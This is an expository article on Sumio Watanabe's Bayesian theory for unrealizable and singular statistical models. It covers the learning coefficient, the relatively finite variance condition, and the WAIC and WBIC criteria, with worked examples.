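# Watanabe's Bayesian theory for unrealizable and nonregular statistical models

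## Wrong models and posteriors that are not normal

*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, a 2018 textbook by Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, describes how Bayesian inference behaves when there is a lot of data. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over a model's unknown parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Its classical large-sample theory assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the source of the data exactly, and that the updated distribution ends up as a narrow normal curve around that setting. Both assumptions are often false. Watanabe's theory describes what remains true without them, and its central quantity measures how much of the parameter space is nearly optimal.

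### The basic quantities

The data X₁, …, Xₙ come independently from a *true distribution* q(x), which the statistician does not know. The statistician supplies a *model* p(x|w), which is a family of distributions with one member for each value of the parameter w (a list of d real numbers), and a *prior* φ(w), a probability distribution over w that does not depend on the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, where Xⁿ stands for the whole sample:

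p(w|Xⁿ) = φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) / Zₙ

The denominator Zₙ, the *marginal likelihood*, is the integral of the numerator over all w, and equals the probability that model and prior together give the data. To predict a new point, a Bayesian does not pick a single w but averages over the posterior:

p(x|Xⁿ) = ∫ p(x|w) p(w|Xⁿ) dw

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log (q(x)/p(x)) dx, is the usual measure of how far a distribution p lies from q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The *log loss* of a parameter w is L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx. It equals the entropy of q, which does not depend on w, plus the divergence from q to p(x|w), so the parameter with the lowest log loss gives the distribution closest to the true distribution q. We write L0 for the lowest log loss and call K(w) = L(w) − L0 the *excess loss*.

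Two further quantities measure the performance of the whole procedure rather than of one parameter. The *free energy* is F = −log Zₙ. The *generalization loss* is G = −∫ q(x) log p(x|Xⁿ) dx, the expected log loss of the Bayesian prediction on a new data point. The average generalization loss after n points equals the increase in average free energy from n to n + 1 points. However, Watanabe (2022) points out in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* that the model with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalization loss.

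### Two ways to depart from the classical case

*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) defines a true distribution q(x) as *realizable* by a model p(x|w) if some parameter w gives p(x|w) = q(x), and as *unrealizable* if none does. The distribution is *regular* for the model if exactly one parameter w₀ minimizes the log loss L(w) and the matrix of second derivatives of L at w₀ (the Hessian) is positive definite, which means that the loss curves upward in every direction. Otherwise it is *singular*. The textbook *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan* (Suzuki, 2023) adds another condition for regularity, that w₀ is not on the boundary of the parameter set.

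Four examples show that the two properties are logically independent. Let N(m, v) be the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. One model is N(a, 1), with one parameter a. The other is N(ab, 1), which contains the same distributions but writes the mean as a product of two parameters. The truth is either N(0, 1) or N(0, 2). For a model distribution with mean m and a truth with variance v, the log loss is ½ log 2π + (v + m²)/2, so the excess loss is m²/2 for either value of v.

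| Model | True distribution | Realizable | Regular | Excess loss K | Divergence at the best parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(a, 1) | N(0, 1) | yes | yes | a²/2 | 0 |
| N(a, 1) | N(0, 2) | no | yes | a²/2 | 0.153 |
| N(ab, 1) | N(0, 1) | yes | no | a²b²/2 | 0 |
| N(ab, 1) | N(0, 2) | no | no | a²b²/2 | 0.153 |

The 0.153 is ½(2 − 1 − log 2). No choice of mean can reduce it, because every distribution in either model has variance 1. Changing the true distribution affects whether the models can realize it, but doesn't change the excess loss. Rewriting the mean as a product makes the model nonregular, even though the model still contains the same distributions.

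For N(ab, 1), the best parameters are those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form the two axes of the plane. At a point on the a-axis other than the origin, the Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 0 and a², so the loss is flat along the axis and curved across it. At the origin, every second derivative is zero.

The cross also appears in models used in practice. *Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model*, an online notebook, uses the mixture (1 − a)N(0, 1) + aN(μ, 1) with a standard normal truth. The second component has no effect if either its weight a or its mean μ is zero, and the other parameter can then take any value. Near the centre of the cross, the excess loss is about a²μ²/2, the same function as before. Similar redundancy arises wherever a model has hidden variables or layers. Watanabe's list of singular models includes normal mixtures, neural networks,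 hidden Markov models, reduced rank regression, Bayes networks and Boltzmann machines.

### Where half the parameter count comes from, and where it fails

In the regular case, K(w) near w₀ is approximately the quadratic ½(w − w₀)ᵀJ(w − w₀), where J is the Hessian of K at w₀. Apart from a random shift of order 1/√n, the posterior density falls off roughly as exp(−nK(w)), so it is approximately normal with covariance (nJ)⁻¹. Its width in each of the d directions is of order 1/√n, so each direction multiplies the marginal likelihood by a factor of that order and adds ½ log n to the free energy.

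That is the origin of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. It estimates the free energy as nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, where ŵ is the maximum likelihood parameter and Lₙ(ŵ) is its average loss on the data. The older Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates the loss on new data as Lₙ(ŵ) + d/n. It adds d/n because fitting, on average, lowers the training loss by d/(2n) and raises the loss on new data by d/(2n).

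A wrong model causes some trouble even without a singularity. If the model is N(a, 1) and the truth is N(0, 2), the posterior is still normal with variance close to 1/n, but the sample mean at its centre has variance 2/n across samples, so the posterior is too narrow. BIC still has the right leading term, but AIC does not, because it adds only 1/n while the average gap between training loss and new loss is 2/n. Watanabe (2010) notes in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* that AIC's correction is reliable when the truth is both realizable and regular.

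On the cross, the quadratic approximation itself fails, and the posterior does not have a normal shape at any sample size. The likelihood of N(ab, 1) depends on the parameters only through the product ab, so the posterior mass forms ridges along the curve where ab equals the sample mean, close to both axes. At a point on the a-axis, the ridge has a width of about 1/(|a|√n). More data make the ridges thinner but barely shorter. With a flat prior on a square, the share of the mass beyond any fixed distance from the centre falls only like 1/log n.

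Both criteria then penalize equivalent models differently. N(a, 1) and N(ab, 1) contain the same distributions, so maximum likelihood selects the same one from each and the loss on new data is identical. AIC nevertheless adds 1/n to the training loss of the first and 2/n to that of the second. The BIC penalties are ½ log n and log n. The marginal likelihood of N(ab, 1) shrinks like (log n)/√n, so the correct penalty is ½ log n − log log n, up to a constant. At n = 1000 this expression is about 1.5, compared with 6.9 for BIC.

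Watanabe's 2022 paper has a simulation of the same failure in a larger model, which approximates an 8 × 8 matrix by a product of two thinner ones. The true matrix had rank 2, and each of the 200 trials used 200 samples. When the model also had rank 2, AIC put the excess loss on new data at 0.068 on average, and the real figure was 0.071. With a model of rank 6, AIC gave 0.150 and the real figure was 0.117. The parameter count behind these numbers already leaves out the directions that do not change the product, so the overestimate is not just a matter of counting obviously idle parameters. (The simulation tests singularity only. The truth was realizable throughout.)

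Even when the truth is regular by the definition above, the posterior can be far from normal at n = 1000. Consider the two-component mixture when the truth is an equal mix of N(0, 1) and N(0.3, 1). This truth is regular because only a weight of 0.5 and a mean of 0.3 reproduce it, so the posterior must eventually become normal. Figures in the 2018 book, reproduced in the notebook *Regular and Singular Models*, show the posteriors for twelve simulated datasets. They are long irregular ridges, different each time, at n = 100 and still at n = 1000. For a plain normal model with unknown mean and spread, the posteriors are round blobs by n = 50.

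It takes so long because the mixture has mean 0.15 and variance 1.0225, and the model also contains N(0.15, 1). Telling them apart requires detecting a variance difference of 0.0225, but the standard error of a sample variance is about 0.045 at n = 1000. The mixture notebook suggests that something like 10,000 points would be enough, which looks optimistic because the standard error would still be 0.014. Even when the truth does not lie on a singularity, a nearby one can therefore govern the posterior at any sample size a practitioner is likely to have.

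### The learning coefficient

If half the parameter count is the wrong number, something has to replace it. Watanabe's replacement is the *learning coefficient* λ, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set of parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and λ is the exponent:

λ = lim (log V(ε) / log ε) as ε → 0

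A small λ means that nearly optimal parameters remain plentiful even under a strict standard of "nearly".

Suppose the excess loss is w₁² + w₂² and the prior is flat near the origin. The parameters with K < ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. This case is regular, and λ is always d/2 in regular cases, where d is the number of parameters. Now suppose the excess loss is w₁²w₂⁴ and the prior is flat on the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The parameters with K < ε take up a fraction 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2) of the square. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Dividing a small ε by 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000, but shrinks the second region's area by a factor of only about 10. Almost all of what remains of the second region lies in a strip along the line w₂ = 0, where the loss rises only as the fourth power of w₂.

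When the excess loss is a product of even powers, with exponents 2k₁, 2k₂ and so on, λ can be read off without computing any area. Let hⱼ be the power of the j-th coordinate in the density of the prior (zero for a flat one). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). For w₁²w₂⁴ these are 1/2 and 1/4. A sum such as w₁² + w₂² needs a change of coordinates first. Setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²), and the change of variables multiplies the density by |u₁|, so k₁ = 1, h₁ = 1 and the ratio is 1 again. (Suzuki's textbook prints 1/2 for this function, having entered the full exponent 2 where the formula wants half of it.)

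For the cross, a²b²/2, both ratios equal 1/2. A tie like this adds a logarithm to the volume, and Watanabe records the number of tied coordinates as the *multiplicity* m, here 2. In general the free energy is

F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

and the average generalization loss is approximately L0 + λ/n. Both formulas hold for singular and for wrong models, provided the log density ratio has relatively finite variance, a condition that can fail only when the truth is unrealizable and singular at once.

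According to the 2022 paper, singularities lower λ below d/2, and the choice of prior does not affect λ as long as the prior density is positive and finite on the best parameters. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "uninformative" choice, does not meet this condition because it is zero at singularities. λ also depends on q as well as on the model, which is a difficulty because q is unknown.

### From the 2009 book to the 2018 book

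Schwarz and others had worked out the realizable and regular case by the early 1990s. Watanabe began publishing on realizable, singular models around 2001, and his *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) was the first full account in English. Of the two 2010 papers, one proved that WAIC, a criterion that estimates generalization loss from the training data, is asymptotically equivalent to cross-validation. The other treated the remaining case, in which the truth is both unrealizable and singular. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2013) introduced WBIC, a companion criterion for the free energy.

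The 2018 book reorders this material so that the algebra comes late. The first three chapters give definitions and general formulas, and chapter 4 treats the regular posterior. Chapter 5 covers what Watanabe calls the "standard" posterior, for which the excess loss is already a product of powers like w₁²w₂⁴. Chapter 6 treats the general posterior using resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It guarantees that coordinate changes like the one above can bring any analytic excess loss into the standard form, one patch of the parameter space at a time. Later chapters cover sampling methods, information criteria and hypothesis tests.

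### Candidates or beliefs

The publisher advertises the book as explaining Bayesian inference "not subjectively but objectively", which reflects a real dispute over whether a model and prior are beliefs. On his web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty*, Watanabe calls a model together with its prior "not a belief but a candidate setting", to be checked against a sample and replaced if it does badly. He contrasts this with an older Bayesianism, which he dates to the 1920s through the 1950s, in which a person had to believe the model and prior before seeing data and was not allowed to test them afterwards.

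A subjective Bayesian in the line of Bruno de Finetti would object to assuming a "true distribution". On this view, probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, and nobody can observe or bet on a true distribution. Watanabe replies in the 2022 paper with de Finetti's own theorem. Anyone who writes down a model and a prior treats the order of the observations as irrelevant. The theorem then implies that their probabilities are the same as if someone had first drawn an unknown distribution q from some distribution over distributions and then drawn the data independently from q. Watanabe argues that people who use a model and a prior therefore contradict themselves if they deny that any q exists.

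The reply is weaker than it needs to be. If a person really holds the model and prior as beliefs, the distribution over q that the theorem gives is just the prior, so q belongs to the model with probability one and the unrealizable case never arises. Considering a q outside the model requires a second, wider set of opinions, and the subjective Bayesian will say that those opinions belonged in the prior from the start, where Bayes' rule could have handled them.

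Watanabe's better argument is practical. The set of all probability distributions is so large, he writes, that a person cannot believe in any specific one, and people cannot write down the wider prior that the subjectivist asks for. His theorems also do not depend on how this dispute is settled, because they describe what happens for a given q, whether q is a fact about the world or a device in someone's reasoning.

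## When the theory covers a true distribution outside the model

The formulas for the free energy and the generalization loss hold for a wrong model as long as the noise in the data dies away fast enough near the best parameters. The condition concerns the *log density ratio*

f(x, w) = log (p(x|w₀) / p(x|w))

where w₀ is a best parameter. It measures how much better w₀ predicts the observation x than w does. Its mean over the true distribution is the excess loss K(w), but a statistician sees only its average over n observations, and the error of that average depends on the mean square of f. In Definition 7 of the 2018 book, Watanabe says that f has *relatively finite variance* if some constant c₀ > 0 satisfies

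E[f(X, w)] ≥ c₀ E[f(X, w)²]

for every parameter w and every best parameter w₀, where X follows the true distribution q. Wherever the excess loss is small, the noise must then be small too.

Watanabe proposed an earlier version of the relatively finite variance condition in 2010 and called it "renormalizable", a term from physics for systems that follow a common law after a suitable rescaling. The earlier version requires K(w) to be at least a fixed multiple of the divergence from the best distribution p₀ to p(x|w). Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, reserve the word "singular" for nonregular cases that satisfy relatively finite variance. Work that applies the theory to neural networks, such as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), also assumes this condition.

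### Which cases satisfy the condition

If the parameter set is closed and bounded, only parameters near the best ones can cause problems, because K stays above some positive number everywhere else.

In a realizable case, p(x|w₀) equals q(x), so the mean of e^(−f) is the integral of p(x|w), which is 1. The excess loss K therefore equals the mean of f + e^(−f) − 1. For small f, f + e^(−f) − 1 is about f²/2, so K is about half the mean square of f and the condition holds.

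In a regular case, f is zero at w₀ and changes at most linearly as w moves away, so its mean square grows at most quadratically with the distance. K grows at least quadratically because the loss curves upward in every direction. So the condition holds again, whether or not the model contains the true distribution.

Neither argument works when the truth is both unrealizable and singular, but the condition can still hold. Take the model N(ab, 1) with the truth N(0, 2). The best distribution is N(0, 1), which gives

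f(x, w) = −abx + a²b²/2

The mean of f is K = a²b²/2. Since X has mean 0 and variance 2, the mean square is 2a²b² + a⁴b⁴/4, which equals K(4 + K). If a and b both run from −1 to 1, K is at most 1/2, so the condition holds with c₀ = 1/4.5. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, finds a mean square of K(2 + K) for normal models with a correct variance and a mean that is any polynomial in the parameters. The wrong variance doubles the noise near the cross but does not change how fast the noise shrinks.

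### From the condition to the formulas

Let Kₙ(w) be the average of f over the sample. The posterior depends on the data only through nKₙ(w), which splits into a systematic part and a noise part:

nKₙ(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) ξₙ(w)

Here ξₙ(w) is the noise divided by √K(w), which has the form 0/0 at a best parameter. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, identifies this indeterminate form as one of two obstacles to a theory of singular models. The other is that the volume of the set of nearly optimal parameters is hard to measure.

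In the cross example, N(ab, 1), ξₙ equals √2 times the sum of the observations divided by √n, with a plus sign where ab is positive and a minus sign where ab is negative. The problem is that ξₙ jumps between these two values across each axis, and the axes are the set of best parameters.

Resolution of singularities deals with both obstacles. In the new coordinates u of each patch, the excess loss is a product of even powers, which Watanabe writes as u^(2k). The powers hⱼ come from the prior density times the Jacobian, the factor by which the change of coordinates scales volume.

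Relatively finite variance bounds the mean square of f by u^(2k)/c₀, so f must vanish at least as fast as u^k wherever u^k does. Since f is analytic (it has a convergent power series in u), u^k divides it, and f = u^k r(x, u) for some well-behaved function r. The quotient f/√K is therefore r, up to a sign. In the example of the cross, u^k is ab/√2 and r is −√2x + ab/√2, which has no jump.

The noise can therefore take the form

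ξₙ(u) = (1/√n) Σ (u^k − r(Xᵢ, u))

This is a sum of independent terms with mean zero, divided by √n. By a version of the central limit theorem for random functions, ξₙ tends to a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. For the cross, ξ on the set of best parameters is a single normal variable with variance 4, whereas the variance would be 2 if the true distribution were N(0, 1).

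The last step is to substitute t = n·u^(2k), which turns the factor by which the data weight a parameter into exp(−t + √t ξ(u)), an expression that no longer contains n. Only parameters with moderate t matter, which means an excess loss of order 1/n. Their prior volume shrinks like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), where λ is now the smallest ratio (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) in any patch, and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it in one patch. The marginal likelihood is thus exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) times this volume times a random factor with a limiting distribution. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy formula of the previous section. The power of n becomes λ log n, the power of log n becomes −(m − 1) log log n, and the random factor becomes the bounded remainder.

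The average generalization loss is E[G] = L0 + λ/n, up to smaller terms. One would expect this from the free energy formula, since E[G] is the increase in average free energy from one more data point and λ log n grows by about λ/n. It still needs its own proof, because a bounded term in the free energy can change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next. Watanabe's proof expands the posterior averages of f directly.

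The leading terms depend on how the model is wrong only through K. Extra noise like that in the cross example changes only the bounded term and the singular fluctuation, a second constant that matters for WAIC. Convergence to the limit can be slow, because the next term in E[G] is −(m − 1)/(n log n). For the cross at n = 1000, this term is more than a quarter the size of λ/n.

### A learning coefficient of 3/4 with three parameters

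Watanabe's 2013 paper works through a model with three parameters and the excess loss

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

This is zero when c = 0 and either a or b is also zero, so the best parameters again form a cross, now inside a three-dimensional space. If the model were regular, λ would be 3/2. The resolution needs four patches:

| Patch | Change of coordinates | K, up to a positive factor | Jacobian, up to sign | Ratios (h + 1)/(2k) |
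|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = u₁u₃, b = u₂, c = u₃ | u₃² | u₃ | 1 |
| 2 | a = u₁, b = u₂u₃, c = u₁(1 − u₂)u₃ | u₁²u₃² | u₁u₃ | 1, 1 |
| 3 | a = u₁, b = u₂, c = u₁u₂(u₂u₃ − 1) | u₁²u₂⁴ | u₁u₂² | 1, 3/4 |
| 4 | a = u₁, b = u₂u₃, c = u₁u₂u₃(u₃ − 1) | u₁²u₂²u₃⁴ | u₁u₂u₃² | 1, 1, 3/4 |

In the third patch, for example, ab + c becomes u₁u₂²u₃, so K is u₁²u₂⁴(1 + u₃²). The coordinate u₂ has 2k = 4 and h = 2, which gives 3/4. No patch has a smaller ratio, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. (The paper prints a slightly different Jacobian for the fourth patch, but the minimum is the same.)

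A change of variables gives the same answer more quickly. Replacing c by s = ab + c does not change volumes, and K becomes s² + a²b⁴. When an excess loss is a sum of two functions of separate parameters, their learning coefficients add. The first term contributes 1/2, and the second, which is the function w₁²w₂⁴ from the previous section, contributes 1/4, so λ = 3/4. At n = 1000, the penalty λ log n is 5.2. Using half the parameter count in place of λ would give 10.4.

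Because λ is a minimum over patches, some singularities do not affect it. Graziani proves that, for a class of polynomial models, λ has the same value where smooth sheets of the model merely cross as it has at ordinary points. Nobody has found λ exactly for most models of practical size, and the known results often assume that the true distribution is realizable, although the theory does not require this. Kurumadani (2026) still makes that assumption in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*.

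### Equally good parameters that give different distributions

In the simplest failure, the model consists of two-dimensional normal distributions with unit variance in each direction and a mean on the unit circle. The parameter is the angle θ, with a uniform prior. The true distribution is a normal with the same variances, centred at the origin. Every point on the circle is at distance 1 from the origin, so every angle has the same log loss and K is zero everywhere.

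Different angles nevertheless give different distributions. For two different angles, the mean of f is zero but its mean square is positive, so no c₀ > 0 satisfies the condition. The same argument applies to any model with two distinct best distributions.

The effect on the free energy is large. The log likelihood depends on θ only through the inner product of the mean vector with S, the sum of the observations. The posterior concentrates around the direction of S, although this direction is pure chance, and the fit there is better than average by |S|. The length |S| averages √(πn/2), so

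E[F] = nL0 − 1.25√n + ¼ log n + O(1)

The O(1) term stays bounded as n grows. At n = 10,000, the second term is about 125. The volume of nearly optimal parameters does not shrink here, so λ is 0, and the standard formula would put E[F] within a bounded distance of nL0.

The generalization loss also behaves oddly, rising as more data arrive. Before any data, the Bayesian prediction averages over the whole circle, and its loss is about 0.42 below L0. At n = 10,000, it is only about 0.006 below. The data push the posterior toward an arbitrary part of the circle, which moves the prediction away from an average that was closer to the true distribution.

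Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, a paper that appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2022, prove a general result for a finite number of best distributions. They divide the parameter set into regions with one best distribution each and assume relatively finite variance within each region. Then

E[F] = nL0 − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1)

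The best distributions have equal losses on average but different losses on any particular sample, and these differences add up to an amount of order √n. The constant μ is the average advantage of the distribution with the lowest loss on the sample, divided by √n. The constants λ̂ and m̂ average the regions' learning coefficients and multiplicities, weighted by the probability that each region contains that distribution. If E[G] has an asymptotic expansion, it is L0 − μ/(2√n) to leading order. With two best distributions, μ is √(V/2π), where V is the variance of the log ratio between them. The circle has infinitely many best distributions, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the direct calculation gives the same form.

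Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the formula on a regression problem in which the true curve rises, stays flat and falls again. The model is an S-shaped curve, which can match the rise or the fall but not both. For sample sizes from 100 to 600, the gap between the simulated free energy and the formula stayed about constant, as it should. (The paper prints a prior that rules out falling curves, which would remove the tie. This is presumably a misprint.)

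Their explanation for the lower generalization loss is less convincing. They suggest that the loss is lower because the posterior selects whichever best distribution is nearest to the data. Selection explains the lower free energy, which is measured on the sample itself, but every best distribution has the same loss L0 on new data, so only a mixture can have a lower loss. With two best distributions, the posterior mixes them substantially only when the sample leaves them nearly tied, which happens with a probability of order 1/√n. The lower generalization loss comes from these samples.

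### A unique best distribution is not enough

Watanabe's 2010 counterexample has only one best parameter. The truth is again the two-dimensional standard normal, and the model's mean is

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1))

The squared distance of this point from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so K = a⁴/2 and the only best parameter is a = 0, with mean (0, 1). Near that point, the curve of means departs from the unit circle only at fourth order in a, so the distribution changes much faster than its loss as a moves away from 0. The mean square of f is about a², and the ratio of K to it is about a²/2. No positive c₀ works because this ratio tends to zero as a does.

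The volume definition gives λ = 1/4, so the standard formula would predict an average generalization loss of L0 + 1/(4n). In fact the difference from L0 is of order n^(−2/3), which is ten times as large as 1/n at n = 1000, and it is negative. The free energy contains a term of order n^(1/3). (The constant printed in the paper for the generalization loss appears to be too large by a factor of 2^(4/3), but the rate is right.)

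Two opposing effects determine the rate. Moving to a raises the expected total loss over the sample by na⁴/2, but chance variation in the sample can lower the total loss by about a√n. These effects balance when a is of order n^(−1/6), where the excess loss per observation is of order n^(−2/3). The posterior concentrates near such a point, with a width of order n^(−1/3).

A parameter drawn from this posterior is worse than the best one, but the Bayesian prediction averages over many such parameters. Their means lie along an arc that bulges away from the origin, so the average of the means lies inside the arc, closer to the true mean. If the posterior variance of a is v, averaging reduces the loss by about v/2, which is also of order n^(−2/3). This reduction is twice the average amount by which a single draw's loss exceeds L0, so the Bayesian prediction's loss is below L0 by that same amount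 on average.

Averaging also produces a gain of this kind in regular models. The gain is roughly half the posterior variance of f, and relatively finite variance limits it to a multiple of the excess loss. Under that condition, Watanabe's theorem gives an average loss of L0 + λ/n, so the gain never exceeds the excess loss when n is large.

Nagayasu and Watanabe predict that √n is the largest order such a departure can reach in the free energy, but they prove no theorem without the condition. They also leave open whether WAIC and WBIC keep their usual properties when the best distribution is not unique. Watanabe's later survey of Bayesian statistics for an unknown information source assumes a single best distribution and cites these two papers for the exceptions.

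### When the condition barely holds

Ignoring an exact tie around a whole circle is risky, even though such a tie requires a coincidence or a symmetry, as a small change to the example shows. If the centre of the true distribution moves from the origin to (δ, 0), with δ = 0.01, the best angle becomes unique, the loss curves upward there, and the case is regular. Relatively finite variance holds, but c₀ is only about δ/2, or 0.005.

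The standard formula is then correct with λ = 1/2, but its bounded term contains −1/(2δ), which is −50. At n = 10,000, λ log n is 4.6, and it does not reach 50 until n is e^100. A statistician cannot check for this directly, because both sides of the condition are averages over the unknown true distribution.

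## WAIC and WBIC, two estimates made from the data alone

The formulas for the free energy and the generalization loss contain L0 and λ, which depend on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's two criteria can be computed from the sample, the model and the prior alone. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates the generalization loss, and WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, estimates the free energy. The proofs for both assume relatively finite variance.

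### Correcting the training loss

The *training loss* T is the average loss of the Bayesian prediction on the data behind it. It is too low as an estimate of the generalization loss G, because the posterior has already adapted to those points. WAIC adds the average posterior variance of each point's log likelihood:

WAIC = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|Xⁿ) + (1/n) Σ Var_w[log p(Xᵢ|w)]

In practice, a statistician draws a few thousand parameters from the posterior, records the log likelihood of every data point under each draw, and computes both terms of WAIC from these values.

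In the earlier example, the model is N(a, 1), the true distribution is N(0, 2), and AIC's correction is too small. With a flat prior, the prediction is N(X̄, 1 + 1/n), where X̄ is the sample mean. On average, the training loss is L0 − 1.5/n and the generalization loss is L0 + 0.5/n, up to smaller terms. The log likelihood of Xᵢ has a posterior variance of about (Xᵢ − X̄)²/n. The squares (Xᵢ − X̄)² average about 2 because the true variance is 2, so WAIC adds about 2/n, which is the gap between the two losses. Adding only 1/n, the correction based on the parameter count, would give an estimate of L0 − 0.5/n, as if the prediction were better than the best distribution in the model.

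The sum of the posterior variances, before dividing by n, is the *functional variance* V. The *singular fluctuation* ν is half the limit of the average of V as n grows. In the example, ν is 1 and λ is 1/2. In general, the average training loss is L0 + (λ − 2ν)/n, which is below the generalization loss by 2ν/n, the amount WAIC adds. For regular cases, Watanabe gives ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹), where J is the Hessian of the log loss at the best parameter and I is the covariance matrix of the gradient of the log likelihood there. If the model contains the true distribution, I equals J and ν is d/2, the same as λ.

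WAIC also treats equivalent models alike when n is large. For N(ab, 1), the posterior distribution of the product ab approaches that of a in N(a, 1), so the correction approaches the same value. With the truth N(0, 1), it is 1/n for both models, whereas AIC penalizes them differently. (The convergence is slow, with a difference that shrinks like 1/log n.)

### Agreement with leave-one-out cross-validation

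Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each point from the other n − 1 and averages the losses. Its expected value therefore equals the expected generalization loss with n − 1 points, for any model. Dividing the posterior by p(Xᵢ|w) removes the influence of Xᵢ, so the method does not require computing n separate posteriors.

To compare it with WAIC, Watanabe defines

c(α) = (1/n) Σ log E_w[p(Xᵢ|w)^α]

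where E_w is the posterior average. The training loss is −c(1), the leave-one-out loss is c(−1), and WAIC is −c(1) + c″(0). The Taylor expansions of the last two around α = 0 agree through the third order. The first difference is one twelfth of the fourth derivative, which is of order 1/n², whereas the excess loss being estimated is of order 1/n.

Watanabe tested this on a small neural network with 18 parameters, whose regression function sums three S-shaped terms. The true function had only one such term. Across 100 samples of 200 points each, WAIC and cross-validation had a correlation of 0.996. The estimates of λ and ν were 5.6 and 7.9, both below 9, which is half the parameter count.

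### Errors that move in opposite directions

Both criteria have a weakness that their definitions do not reveal. For large n,

(G − L0) + (WAIC − Lₙ(w₀)) = 2λ/n

up to smaller terms, and the same holds for leave-one-out cross-validation. The right-hand side is not random. When a sample happens to produce a worse prediction than usual, WAIC therefore comes out lower than usual, relative to the loss of the best parameter on that sample. In the regression experiment, the correlation between WAIC and the true generalization error was −0.87.

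Watanabe writes that this relation has no intuitive explanation yet, but the reason can be seen in the model N(a, 1) when the best value of a is 0. If the sample mean is X̄, the loss on new data rises by X̄²/2, and the loss on the sample falls below that of the best parameter by the same amount. The variance term does not depend on X̄.

Choosing a model by WAIC lowers the generalization loss on average over samples, but the chosen model may not be the best one for the sample at hand. Suppose the data come from N(0, 1) and the candidate models are N(0, 1), which has no parameters to estimate, and N(a, 1). WAIC selects the larger model when nX̄² exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of samples at any large n, and those are the samples in which the larger model predicts worst.

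Watanabe's remedy is *adjusted cross-validation*. The statistician splits the sample into parts of n₁ and n₂ points and computes the posterior from the first part only. The criterion is a weighted sum of the leave-one-out loss on the first part, with weight n₁/n, and the same posterior's prediction loss on the second part, with weight n₂/n. If the first part is unrepresentative, the first loss is too low and the second too high. In regular models with equal halves, these errors cancel, and the variance of the estimated excess loss is half that of leave-one-out cross-validation. For singular models, the variance comparison is an open problem.

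However, adjusted cross-validation estimates the loss after n₁ points, and converting this to the loss after n points requires Lₙ(w₀), which is known only in simulations. Without the conversion, splitting the data into equal halves doubles the complexity penalty from λ/n to 2λ/n. This favours smaller models when the candidates have different best losses.

### WBIC and the single temperature

A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power β, the *inverse temperature*, before multiplying it by the prior. At β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and at β = 0 it is the prior. WBIC is the average total loss on the sample over one tempered posterior:

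WBIC = E_w^β[nLₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n

At n = 1000, β is about 0.14.

To see why one temperature is enough, let F(β) be minus the log of the integral of the prior times the tempered likelihood. F(0) is 0 and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F(β) is the average of nLₙ(w) at inverse temperature β, so the free energy is the integral of this average from β = 0 to β = 1. Computing the integral directly requires sampling at many temperatures, but by the mean value theorem, there is a β* between 0 and 1 at which the average equals the free energy. This β* is unique because the average falls as β rises.

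The value of β* depends on the data, but Watanabe proves that β* log n tends to 1. For small β, the average is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β, and the free energy is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n. These approximations are equal at β = 1/log n, whatever the value of λ.

The error of WBIC has a random part, U√(λ log n/2), where U is approximately normal with mean zero. This part vanishes for regular cases and for models that multiply two matrices, because contributions from the two sides of the singularity cancel. They need not cancel for the previous section's three-parameter model, which has λ = 3/4. If that model can realize the truth, the random part has a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 at n = 1000, compared with a penalty λ log n of 5.2.

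WBIC also misses the log log n term and the bounded term of the free energy, and the bounded term can be large. For N(a, 1) with a uniform prior on a wide interval, WBIC equals BIC. Widening the interval a hundredfold adds log 100, or 4.6, to the free energy but practically nothing to WBIC. That increase is larger than the whole penalty ½ log n at n = 1000, which is 3.5.

### Estimating λ, and WAIC, from tempered posteriors

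Averages at two temperatures give an estimate of λ, because the unknown term nLₙ(w₀) cancels:

λ ≈ (E_w^β₁[nLₙ(w)] − E_w^β₂[nLₙ(w)]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

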